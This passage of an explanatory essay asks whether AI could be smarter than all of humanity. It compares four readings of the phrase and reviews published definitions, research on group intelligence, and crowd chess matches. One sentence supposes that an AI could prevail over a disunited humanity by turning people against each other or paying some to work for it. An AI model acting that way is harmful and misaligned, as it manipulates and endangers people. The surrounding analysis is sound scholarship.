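# Can an AI Be Smarter Than All of Humanity, and Can a System Built from Human Knowledge Exceed Its Makers?

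## What is being asked, and four meanings of "smarter than humanity"

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) whose intellectual abilities go well beyond those of people. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965 and to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people. Those who argue about whether such a system is possible often treat two separate questions as one. The first is whether an AI could surpass humanity working together, or only any single person. The second is whether a system built from human knowledge can exceed the people who supplied that knowledge.

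An AI that proves theorems better than any living mathematician might well achieve less over twenty years than the few thousand people who work on number theory. Those people have journals, seminars and students, and they try many approaches at once and catch one another's mistakes. Whether the AI was trained on the mathematical literature or started from bare axioms with a proof checker to verify its attempts, it could outperform both the best individual mathematician and the research community, only the individual, or neither.

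The questions overlap in one point. The claim that a system derived from human knowledge cannot exceed human capability (the "derivation claim") depends on what "human capability" means. It could mean what the best contributor can do or what all the contributors could do together, and someone could reasonably reject the claim in the first sense while accepting it in the second. So the meaning of "smarter than humanity" has to be settled first.

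### How developers train a language model

Most of the current argument is about language models, programs that learn to predict text and can then produce it. The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the human record, meaning the texts, games, data and other traces that people have left behind. Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next would have received a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

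The human record holds the work of experts and a great deal of work by people who were wrong. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what comes next in each particular text, whichever kind it is, so a well-pretrained model can continue a bad game of chess as convincingly as a good one.

After pretraining, developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempts are scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. The scores may come from human raters or from a verifier, which is a check that doesn't depend on the model's own assessment, such as a proof checker or the result of a game. Pretraining rewards resemblance to what people have written, while reinforcement learning rewards any high-scoring answer, even one that no person has ever produced, so the two stages have different implications for the derivation claim.

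A setting called temperature affects a model's answers after training is over. At each step the model outputs a list of candidates with raw scores z, and the program turns these into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. When T is near zero, the program picks the first candidate almost every time. Lowering the temperature makes the answers much less varied and can change test results, even though the model itself stays the same.

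### The four readings

The phrase "smarter than all humans" is ambiguous, like "stronger than all the villagers." A carthorse may be stronger than any one villager but weaker than forty of them pulling together on the same rope. "Smarter than all humans" can be read in both of these ways, and in others.

We write s(a, t) for the score that agent a gets on task t, where an agent can be a person, a team or a machine. We call the AI in question A.

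- The individual reading: A is better overall than any one person. With a weight w(t) for the importance of each task, the total Σ w(t)·s(A, t) is larger than Σ w(t)·s(h, t) for every person h.
- The best-expert reading: A is better on each task than the best person at that task. For every task t and every person h, s(A, t) is larger than s(h, t).
- The organised-group reading: A is better on each task than the best existing team or institution with its tools. For every task t and every such group G, s(A, t) is larger than s(G, t).
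- The all-humanity reading: A is better than everything people could do together if they cooperated well. For every task t, s(A, t) is larger than s*(t), the best score that all people could reach under the best way of organising them.

Some invented scores out of 100 show how far apart these are.

| Agent | Law | Chemistry | Chess | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 90 | 40 | 30 | 53 |
| Chemist | 30 | 85 | 40 | 52 |
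| Chess player | 40 | 30 | 95 | 55 |
| Best existing team for each task | 93 | 90 | 95 | 93 |
| All people, well organised | 97 | 96 | 98 | 97 |
| First AI | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Second AI | 91 | 87 | 96 | 91 |
| Third AI | 94 | 92 | 97 | 94 |

When the three tasks are weighted equally, the first AI meets the individual reading by 25 points, even though at least one person beats it on each task. The second AI beats each specialist in the specialist's own subject but loses to the teams in law and chemistry. The third beats the teams but falls short of what everyone could do together.

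The readings run from weakest to strongest, and each implies the ones before it. An AI that is ahead of every person on every task is also ahead on any weighted total, as long as no weight is negative and at least one is positive. An AI that beats every existing group also beats every person, if a person working alone counts as a group. All people together can match any existing team by letting that team do the work without interference, so an AI that beats all of humanity also beats every existing team.

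That last step assumes that a group scores at least as well as its best member, which is not always true. It is true whenever the group can hand the task to that member and submit the answer unchanged. For this, the others must know who is best, or recognise the best answer when they see it, and be willing to defer. They must also find the right person within the time that the task allows. A committee that averages its members' opinions may do worse than its best member, and only experiments can show how real groups perform. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) settles the matter in its definition of superintelligence, which compares the AI with the best that a large and well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group".

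In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) denies that a company or the scientific community is a superintelligence, partly because such bodies are not intellects and partly because they do much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". That is true of the community as it stands, but if it appointed a spokesperson, it could converse as well as the spokesperson does, so the example counts against groups only if delegation is not allowed. The same paper also notes that a new computer chip then required roughly 400 engineers. Even the best single person could hardly score at all on that task, and a chip company would learn very little from a comparison with individuals.

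In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) object that most talk of superhuman AI compares a machine's essay or diagnosis with one person's, whereas human achievements come out of shared language, institutions and learning across generations. That is a good reason to include the group readings. They also call the whole comparison a category error, which seems too strong, since we can score a laboratory or a law firm on a task just as we can score a person.

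The all-humanity reading is odd because it compares the AI with people cooperating more fully than they ever have. An AI could fail to be smarter than humanity in this sense and still prevail in a conflict with it because, as *How can an AGI be smarter than all of humanity?* points out, humanity is not unified and an AI could turn people against each other or pay some of them to work for it.

### What a comparison has to hold fixed

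The notation leaves out the terms of the contest, such as time, which affect the score. Genewein and colleagues require the AI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of experts, about as many as in a whole specialised research field, who work together on a single problem for ten years. The AI must also finish in a tenth of that time or less.

The comparison also depends on budget, and AI is getting cheaper to run. The same researchers estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years. An AI that loses to a human team on an equal budget today could therefore win in a few years without becoming more capable. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) gives the lack of a specified budget as one reason why "human-level" is not a usable definition. The other reasons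 are that people differ widely in schooling and access to tools, and that nobody has agreed on the tasks.

The comparison also depends on which tools the humans may use, above all whether they may use AI. If they may use the system they are competing with, they can always submit its answer as their own. Their score would then never be below its score, and no AI could surpass humanity at anything. Genewein and colleagues consider a related problem, in which humans first invent a superintelligence and then use it to solve the task. They rule this out by limiting their imaginary experts to the technology and culture of 2010. They also consider an alternative definition, under which an AI counts as superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its general performance. They judge that bar to be higher, potentially by quite a bit, and keep their original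 definition.

We also need to say what counts as one AI. A developer can copy a model perfectly and run the copies side by side, and Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances. When one person is compared with a million copies, the AI is the group and the human is the individual, the reverse of comparing a single AI with humanity.

The last issue is the list of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to settle claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with the breadth of a person), observes that a performance claim is only as general as its task set. It adds that whoever makes the claim chooses the tasks and can widen or narrow the set afterwards. This problem affects all four readings, and it is worse for the individual reading because the claimant can also choose the weights.

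### Which reading the published definitions use

The earliest well-known definition is from Good (1966), a paper that many later writers date to 1965. It describes an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is the best-expert reading rather than the individual one, because the machine must surpass any man at all of his intellectual activities. It must therefore beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best playwright at plays. From this definition, Good went on to predict an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines.

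Bostrom wrote of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he included social skill, wisdom and scientific creativity among those fields. This too is the best-expert reading, though "practically" allows a few exceptions. In his later book, as Wilks quotes it, Bostrom refers to "the best current human minds". The word "current" keeps the human standard fixed during the comparison.

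*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, grades AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. From the second level up, performance is graded by percentile among adults who have the relevant skill. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while "Superhuman", the fifth and top level, means outperforming 100 per cent of humans. A general system at that level would do a wide range of tasks "at a level that no human can match". This is again the best-expert reading. Because the scale compares systems with individuals, it has no higher grade for outperforming groups of people. A machine slightly better than the world's best chemist would get the same grade as one better than the whole chemical industry.

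Genewein and colleagues, including Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg from the earlier team, instead require a superintelligence to exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. This definition doesn't exactly match any of the four meanings. The experts cooperate better than any existing institution does, which brings the definition close to the all-humanity meaning, but they are limited to the tools of 2010, which makes them easier to beat than a laboratory using today's software. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building such systems, likewise reserves the word "superintelligence" for systems capable of feats that "no human or even collection of humans" could perform.

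Other texts leave the matter open, including the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Its introduction describes the aim of many leading AI companies as systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which could mean all humans individually or all humans together. The sentence that people sign calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, but it doesn't define superintelligence. The ambiguity could matter a good deal, because the prohibition would bind much earlier on the best-expert reading than on the all-humanity reading. The best-expert reading is probably the more natural one, since "outperform all humans" usually means that nobody does better,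 but a lawyer could argue for either.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has given separate dates for AI surpassing any single human and AI surpassing all humans combined. In October 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported, he expected AI to do anything a human can do within a year or two, and to do "what all humans can do combined" perhaps three years after that. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he thought AI might be "smarter than any human by the end of this year" and expected it to be "smarter than all of humanity collectively" by 2030 or 2031, in the wording of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026*. The gap between the two forecasts had grown from about three years to four or five. The nearer date had also slipped from the end of 2025, which was his forecast in April 2024 according to Chris Morris (2024)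 in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*.

Musk's more recent wording is harder to match to one of the four readings. In June 2026 he wrote that AI would probably exceed "the sum" of human intelligence within five years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Eclipse Human Intelligence in 5 Years*. A sum fits none of the four readings, because the abilities of people who cooperate do not simply add up. A month later he gave an interview to The Economist. Ingham (2026) reported the forecast in the same terms as the headline, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant (October 2026) took him to mean that AI would handle any task better than a human. Five years from July 2026 is roughly the date he had earlier given for AI surpassing all of humanity, so a reader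 who sees only the headline cannot tell which forecast it refers to.

The word "superintelligence" no longer necessarily means an AI that is smarter than humans. Kommersant reports that in late September 2026 President Trump signed an order that has US federal agencies use the word in place of "artificial intelligence".

### An encyclopedia, a chess engine and a language model

A large encyclopedia holds more facts than any person can remember. It is better at supplying a recorded fact than anyone alive and than each of its own contributors, which is a small reason to doubt the crudest form of the derivation claim. It is not better than the contributors taken together, since each fact in it came from one of them. It scores zero on most other tasks, so it fails even the individual reading unless recall counts for nearly all of the total score.

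A chess engine is a stronger case in a narrower domain. Morris and colleagues place Stockfish, a leading chess program, in the "Superhuman" row for narrow systems, beside AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists. If chess were the only task, Stockfish would meet the best-expert reading. It would very likely meet the group readings too, as long as the humans had to play without computers. If they could use computers, they could run Stockfish themselves and play its moves, so it would no longer be superior even though it played as well as before.

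A present-day language model is harder to classify. On the individual reading, it has a strong case if the weights are spread over intellectual work, because no one person drafts contracts, writes software and answers medical questions in dozens of languages. The case fails if much of the weight is on cooking or nursing. The evidence is stronger for particular tasks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, finds that models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions and laboratory troubleshooting in chemistry and biology. However, this compares models with a sample of experts, and the best-expert reading requires a comparison with the best one.

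Mathematics gives better examples, because an open problem is by definition one that nobody, including the best expert, has solved. Genewein and colleagues' list of AI results from 2026 includes a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with an outside force added, can break down in finite time. It also includes a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. On those tasks AI went beyond what the research community had achieved. Nobody has tested whether it went beyond what all mathematicians could have achieved if they had dropped everything else.

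But the three stronger readings cover every task, so one weak spot is enough to fail them. The same researchers describe current models as superhuman in many respects but still not general enough to count as AGI, which they define as matching only a median person on most cognitive tasks. Some of the weak spots are very close to the strong ones. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a pattern familiar to users, in which a model answers one question correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. Average scores hide these failures, so a model can do well on the individual reading while failing the best-expert reading on thousands of small tasks.

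### The objection that intelligence has no single scale

All of this assumes that comparing minds makes sense. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, disputed that in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog, The Technium. He argues that intelligence is a bundle of many kinds of thinking, each with its own range, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. His best evidence comes from animals. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He thinks the same is true of machines. A calculator excels at arithmetic and a search engine stores billions of pages, but he considers neither smarter than people in general, only different.

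Against the individual reading this has real force. "Better overall" needs weights, and different weights can give different winners. The most ambitious attempt to supply them is the Legg–Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues take as their inspiration. It runs over every task that a computer could in principle pose, and averages an agent's performance V with weights that favour simple tasks:

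Υ(a) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(a, μ)

Here μ is a task and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit in that program halves the task's weight. The measure gives any agent a single score, but there is no general way to calculate K, and the tasks with short programs may not be the ones people care about. The researchers say that they do not use the score literally, and they mention restricting it to tasks of present or future human interest.

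The other three readings need no common scale. An AI that is ahead on every task is ahead however the tasks are weighted, much as a student with the top mark in every subject is top of the class whether Latin or physics counts for more. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) defines superhuman AI for games in a similar way. The AI must outperform a given human player in at least one game and never do worse than that player in any other, and human experts must never judge its play to be below average. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise argues that "all tasks" remains a coherent standard for expert-level AI even when abilities are very uneven. It adds that unevenness makes progress hard to judge. A system ahead in 80 per cent of domains may be close to meeting the standard or far from it, depending on what the other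 20 per cent contain.

Kelly's squirrel is still a problem for the task-by-task standard. If "every task" includes finding acorns, then people are not smarter than squirrels, which hardly anyone would accept. Without limits, the standard is too strict to be useful, which is presumably why the published definitions use "practically every", "virtually all" or "essentially all", and why some cover only cognitive tasks or things that people want done. Someone has to decide which tasks count, and this brings back a little of the choice involved in setting weights.

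Kelly also makes a prediction that is easy to mistake for part of his conceptual point. He writes that "No one entity will do all we do better", because every design involves trade-offs and a mind that does everything will lose to specialised ones. If he is right, no system will ever satisfy the best-expert reading or any reading above it. But a prediction that could turn out true or false can't be about a meaningless concept. The prediction also depends heavily on the words "one entity". Kelly grants that machines as a class already beat any individual at running, lifting and cutting, while no single machine beats an average person at everything. The distinction between one machine and a class of machines is clear for a crane and a lathe, which are separate objects. It is much less clear for software, where one system can contain thousands of specialised copies and pass each task to whichever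 is best at it.

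## When a group of people outperforms its best member

The all-humanity reading sets the highest of the four standards, but how far it exceeds the best-expert reading depends on the task. On some tasks humanity as a whole can do little more than its most capable member, while on others that member would get almost nowhere alone. Groups outperform individuals mainly by pooling judgments made separately, letting each person specialise, and keeping what earlier generations worked out.

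### Pooling independent judgments

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the simplest case of pooling in 1785. In his theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets it out, a group chooses between two options, such as guilty and not guilty, by majority vote. Each voter has the same probability p of being right. The voters are also independent, so whether one of them is right has no bearing on whether another is. For an odd number n of voters, the probability of a correct majority is

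P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k above n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. With p = 0.6 and three voters, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. With 11 voters the figure is about 75 per cent, and with 101 it is about 98 per cent. A single expert who is right 90 per cent of the time is therefore worth about 40 of these mediocre voters. If p is only 0.4, numbers make things worse, and a majority of 101 voters is right about 2 per cent of the time.

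These figures depend heavily on the jurors' errors being independent. Suppose four trials in five are straightforward, and each juror judges them correctly 70 per cent of the time. In the fifth, a forged document misleads people, and each juror is right only 20 per cent of the time. Each juror is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, since 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. But a jury of 101 gets nearly every straightforward trial right and nearly every forged one wrong, so it is right about 80 per cent of the time, and even a jury of a million would do no better.

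Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that the difficulty is general. Whether voters count as competent or as independent depends on which notion of probability one uses, and no notion justifies both assumptions at once. The forged document is an example. In trials with a forgery, the jurors may well err independently, but each is more likely to be wrong than right. Averaged over all trials, each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, but their errors are correlated.

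Voting removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that people share. The same holds for a language model that in effect takes a vote of its sources, and for copies of one AI, which may all make the same mistake. Voting also only selects among options that somebody has already proposed.

### Specialists and inherited knowledge

Specialisation lets a group do things that no member could do or even fully understand. If one branch of engineering takes five years to learn, a person with a forty-year career could learn eight at most, with no time left to use them. As a group, the 400 engineers whom Bostrom counted behind a single computer chip don't face that limit, but they have to fit their work together without each knowing what the others know. In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, gives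 the example of Kaizen, a system for improving production that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. He says nobody can teach every line worker everything about making a car, so managers have to bet on which information matters most to each of them. In his account, workers who received well-chosen information about the wider process could better improve their own step.

Knowledge also builds up over generations. In *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition* (1999), the psychologist Michael Tomasello compares this to a ratchet. People copy a tool or practice accurately enough that it doesn't slip back, and then somebody improves it. He argues that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would think much like other great apes.

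In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the explorers Burke and Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861 and tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate. The Yandruwandha's way of preparing it protected them from an enzyme in the plant that destroys vitamin B1. The explorers left out some of the steps, grew weaker while eating plenty, and died. They were capable men, but they couldn't work out in a few weeks what the Yandruwandha had learned over many generations. Henrich also argues that population size matters. Most learners copy a skilled person imperfectly, but a few do better than their teacher, and a larger population contains more of those few.

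Humanity outperforms its cleverest member more because of specialisation than because of inherited knowledge, since that member inherits knowledge too. The best living mathematician uses calculus, decimal notation and several centuries of other people's proofs. Comparing an AI with "one person" therefore means comparing it with that person plus whatever inherited knowledge they have had time to learn.

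### Tasks where numbers help and tasks where they hurt

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted group tasks by how the members' efforts combine. In an additive task the efforts add up, so twenty volunteers searching a hillside for a lost walker can cover about twenty times as much ground as one. In a disjunctive task, such as a puzzle, one right answer is enough, so the result depends on the best member. In a conjunctive task, such as climbing on a shared rope, everyone has to succeed, so the result depends on the weakest member.

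If ten people work independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 65 per cent. When all ten must do their own part correctly, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that nobody fails is only 35 per cent. Most large projects contain both kinds of task. To make a chip, somebody has to have a good idea about the design, and every block of the circuit has to work.

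According to the University of Oregon lecture notes *Task performance*, a group should outperform its best member on additive tasks but only match that member on disjunctive ones, and only if it recognises who that member is. On conjunctive tasks, a group can reduce the loss in performance by matching people to the parts that suit them, if the work is divisible. On compensatory tasks, the group averages its members' estimates and should do better than most of them because the errors partly cancel.

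All of this describes what a group could achieve. Its actual productivity, according to a textbook from BCcampus, a Canadian publisher of open teaching materials, equals its potential productivity minus process loss plus process gain. Some of the loss occurs because people try less hard when others share the work. Some comes from coordination, which quickly gets harder as a group grows. Five people form 10 pairs who may need to talk, and fifty form 1,225. According to another BCcampus chapter, the most effective size for a working group is about four or five, though groups of very able people may gain from being larger.

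Organisations of thousands can exist because they avoid most of those conversations by splitting the work into parts that small teams can do separately. When a task is hard to split, extra people may hinder more than they help.

### Evidence from small groups

Psychologists have tried to measure the intelligence of groups, much as they do for individuals. The best-known attempt is *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010). In the first study, 40 groups of three each spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiations, and then played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single statistical factor, which the researchers call c, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores, and the next factor for only 18 per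 cent. In tests of individual intelligence, the first factor usually accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation.

Surprisingly, c was only weakly related to the members' intelligence. It predicted the checkers result well (a correlation of 0.52), but its correlations with the members' average intelligence (0.19) and the smartest member's intelligence (0.27) were not statistically significant. With only 40 groups, a measured correlation of 0.27 is compatible with a true value from about zero to above 0.5. A second study of 152 groups produced a similar factor. When both studies were combined, the correlations with intelligence were still low, at 0.15 and 0.19, but were statistically significant. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and worse when a few people dominated the conversation.

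Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor of collective intelligence, c. How a group worked together predicted c best, followed by the members' individual skill. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that all 22 studies came from the same research network and that the analysis left out published work by others, most of which reached different conclusions. They cite Bates and Gupta, who found that members' average IQ explained around 80 per cent of the differences between groups, which would mean that c mostly reflects individual intelligence. In Rowe, Hattie and Munro's own experiment, with 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the results better than one, although 29 groups is a small sample for that kind of analysis.

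*g versus c*, an earlier meta-analysis by Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), found a correlation of 0.26 between c and performance on other group tasks, half the figure from the first checkers study. Woolley, who led the 2010 study, has since moved away from a single simple factor. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed data from 22 studies with the same totals of people and groups, and favoured a hierarchy in which collective memory, attention and reasoning are distinct parts.

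However this dispute ends, c compares groups with each other, so it doesn't show whether a group did better than its best member would have done alone. Research on "synergy" addresses that question. In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (2014), Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues distinguish weak synergy, in which a group beats its average member, from strong synergy, in which it beats its best. In two experiments, they varied the rule groups used to make decisions. Strong synergy was most likely when an analogy led the group to find its best member and build on that person's answer, rather than simply to collaborate.

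Strong synergy does occur. *Collective Benefits and Efficiency in Coupled Echo State Networks* (2026) cites experiments in which two people working together did better than either could alone. It also cites cases where talking did harm, such as groups that recalled fewer different items from a category than the same number of people working separately. *Cognitive synergy in groups and group-to-individual transfer of decision-making competencies* describes strong synergy as "not easy to achieve", and *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports the same difficulty in teams of AI agents. The order of the four readings partly depends on the assumption that a group scores at least as well as its best member. This assumption is therefore safe for an ideally organised humanity, but it is often false for a real committee.

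### The theorem that diversity beats ability

Hong and Page (2004) offered a mathematical reason to expect strong synergy in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their model, each possible answer to a problem has a value. A solver is a rule that takes an answer and either improves it or leaves it alone, and the solvers in a group take turns until none of them can improve the answer. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) includes a small example with four answers, here worth 25, 50, 75 and 100.

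| Starting answer | Solver 1 reaches | Solver 2 reaches | Solver 3 reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 75 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 75 | 68.75 | 68.75 |

Solver 1 is the best individual but gets stuck at 50. Solver 2 can move from 50 to 75, and Solver 1 can then finish, so together they always reach 100. Solvers 2 and 3 never reach 100 unless they start there. Yet as a pair they always get to at least 75 and average 81.25, which beats Solver 1. (Romaniega writes that no group without Solver 1 can do so in this example, but his own averages imply otherwise.)

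The theorem generalises the example. It assumes that every solver sometimes gets stuck, that any answer short of the best can be improved by at least one solver, and that extra copies of one solver add nothing. Under these assumptions, a large enough random group will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals.

In the 2014 article *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson objects that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She explains the proof with a die whose six faces stand for six solvers. If you throw it 50 times, the resulting group almost certainly contains all six. If you throw it 10,000 times and keep the best 50 results, the group almost certainly consists of 50 copies of the best solver. By assumption, those 50 copies do no better than one, while the six different solvers together always succeed. An employer can't clone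 job applicants, so the theorem gives no guidance on hiring, one of the uses Page proposed for it. Thompson also found that the theorem was false as originally stated and needed the added condition that no two answers have the same value.

Hong and Page had also run a simulation in which solvers looked for the highest of 2,000 values, and ten solvers chosen at random from 6,840 beat the ten best. Thompson repeated it and got the same result. But when she put together groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups, so she attributes the original result to randomness rather than diversity. The result also depends on how much the values of neighbouring answers differ. When they are similar, teams of top performers tend to win. After replicating the models, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concluded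 that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't show when.

A modest but useful claim survives the criticism. A group beats its best member if someone else can make progress from the point where that member gets stuck, and if the group can tell that the new answer is better.

### Two chess champions against the world

Chess tests the second condition well, because a crowd has to choose one move at a time and the game exposes bad choices. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then widely regarded as the world's best player, faced more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose each move by vote. One of their four young official advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a growing tree of possible continuations and added ideas from the public forum, including some from much stronger players. The crowd followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

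Computer analysis later showed that the game was a theoretical draw at that point. On move 54 the crowd followed Krush again and chose a losing move, although another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended one that would have held the draw. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. The crowd had the right answer but didn't recognise it, which is how Steiner's scheme would lead one to expect a group to fail at a disjunctive task.

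The article *How can an AGI be smarter than all of humanity?* uses this match to argue that greater numbers don't necessarily outweigh greater ability. That's true, but the match was not a clean test because many in the crowd used chess programs, while Kasparov read the crowd's forum and took advice from two other players.

The crowd did better in 2025, when a team of about 143,000 drew with Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player, after 32 moves, as TarjeiJS reported in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. They played a version of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces, which makes memorised openings less useful. The crowd had five coaches and wrote more than 30,000 forum comments. It nearly lost on move five, when 35 per cent voted for a move that would have given away a piece, and the better move won by only 700 votes. The crowd cast 508,000 votes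 in all, or about 16,000 per move, so roughly one registered player in nine voted on a typical move.

The crowd's size alone may not explain the draw. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024, and that Carlsen beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014. These games also don't show whether a crowd can beat its own best member, because the champion always played against the crowd. The draw does show that people who would almost all lose to Carlsen individually can hold him to a draw together, given weeks to think, good advice and a way of comparing ideas.

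### Whether institutions are already superintelligent

If organised groups can do what no member can, superintelligence may not be new. Weyl argued this in a November 2025 talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, saying that "corporations, democracies, religions, cultures" all have capabilities that people lack on their own. The Harvard Gazette reports his view that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. One could add markets, which move steel or grain to where it is needed although each participant knows at most a fraction of the reasons. Weyl sees AI as another way to map and extend human relationships, and he thinks engineers who treat it as a separate mind build more dangerous and less useful systems.

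The usual reply is that these examples are real but don't amount to superintelligence. *Are corporations superintelligent* grants that a company can design every part of a smartphone, because the work splits into pieces that individual people can do in parallel. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute or play great chess at one second per move. Ten thousand average physicists probably would not have found general relativity in Einstein's place. On this view, adding people lets a corporation do more ordinary thinking at once without improving the quality of any single thought.

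Speed seems to rule out calling any institution superintelligent in the best-expert sense, since a single chess master beats any committee at one second per move. The Einstein example is harder to judge, because nobody can rerun history. Suppose an average physicist had one chance in 100,000 of finding the theory. Ten thousand of them working independently would have had about a 10 per cent chance, and a million would almost certainly have succeeded. But if the theory required a step that no average physicist could take, no number of them would have found it.

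Inherited knowledge can change which of these cases applies, because it can break one impossible step into several difficult ones. Einstein benefited from this when he developed general relativity. The theory needs a geometry of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann and others had developed decades earlier. Einstein learned of it from his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician.

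## The principle that a product cannot exceed its maker

Many people find it paradoxical that a machine could go further than the people who built it, though nobody finds it paradoxical that Einstein went further in physics than anyone who had taught him. There is an old argument for their view: an effect can contain no more than its cause supplies, and the designer is the cause of the machine, so the machine cannot exceed the designer. The derivation claim has the same structure, with everyone who contributed to the human record in the designer's place.

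If "exceed" covers every ability, the conclusion is false. A crane can lift more than the engineer who designed it can. The Roman poet Horace, who offered to teach poetry while writing none, compared himself to a whetstone, which sharpens steel although it can't cut. Defenders of the argument usually mean only intelligence or originality, but then they need to explain why the limit applies to these and not to strength or sharpness. A general principle about causes can't explain the difference, because it would apply to cranes as well.

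### Descartes and the whole cause

René Descartes gave the premise about causes its best-known wording in his *Meditations* (1641), where he wrote that an "efficient and total cause" must contain at least as much reality as its effect. He used the principle to argue for God's existence, reasoning that a finite mind could not have produced his idea of an infinitely perfect being unaided. In his replies to critics, he also applied the principle to machines. If someone has in mind the design of a very intricate machine, he argued, the intricacy must have come from somewhere. The person may have seen such a machine before, studied mechanics thoroughly, or been clever enough to invent it.

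The principle applies only to the "total" cause of a thing. Some critics objected that sun, rain and earth produce flies and plants, as people then commonly believed, although none of the three is alive. Descartes answered that animals without reason contain nothing that lifeless matter lacks, and that if they did, sun, rain and earth were not their whole cause. Similarly, if a machine outperforms its designer, one can answer that the designer was not its whole cause. So the principle sets no limit on a machine until someone has listed everything that went into it.

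### Lovelace and Turing on originality

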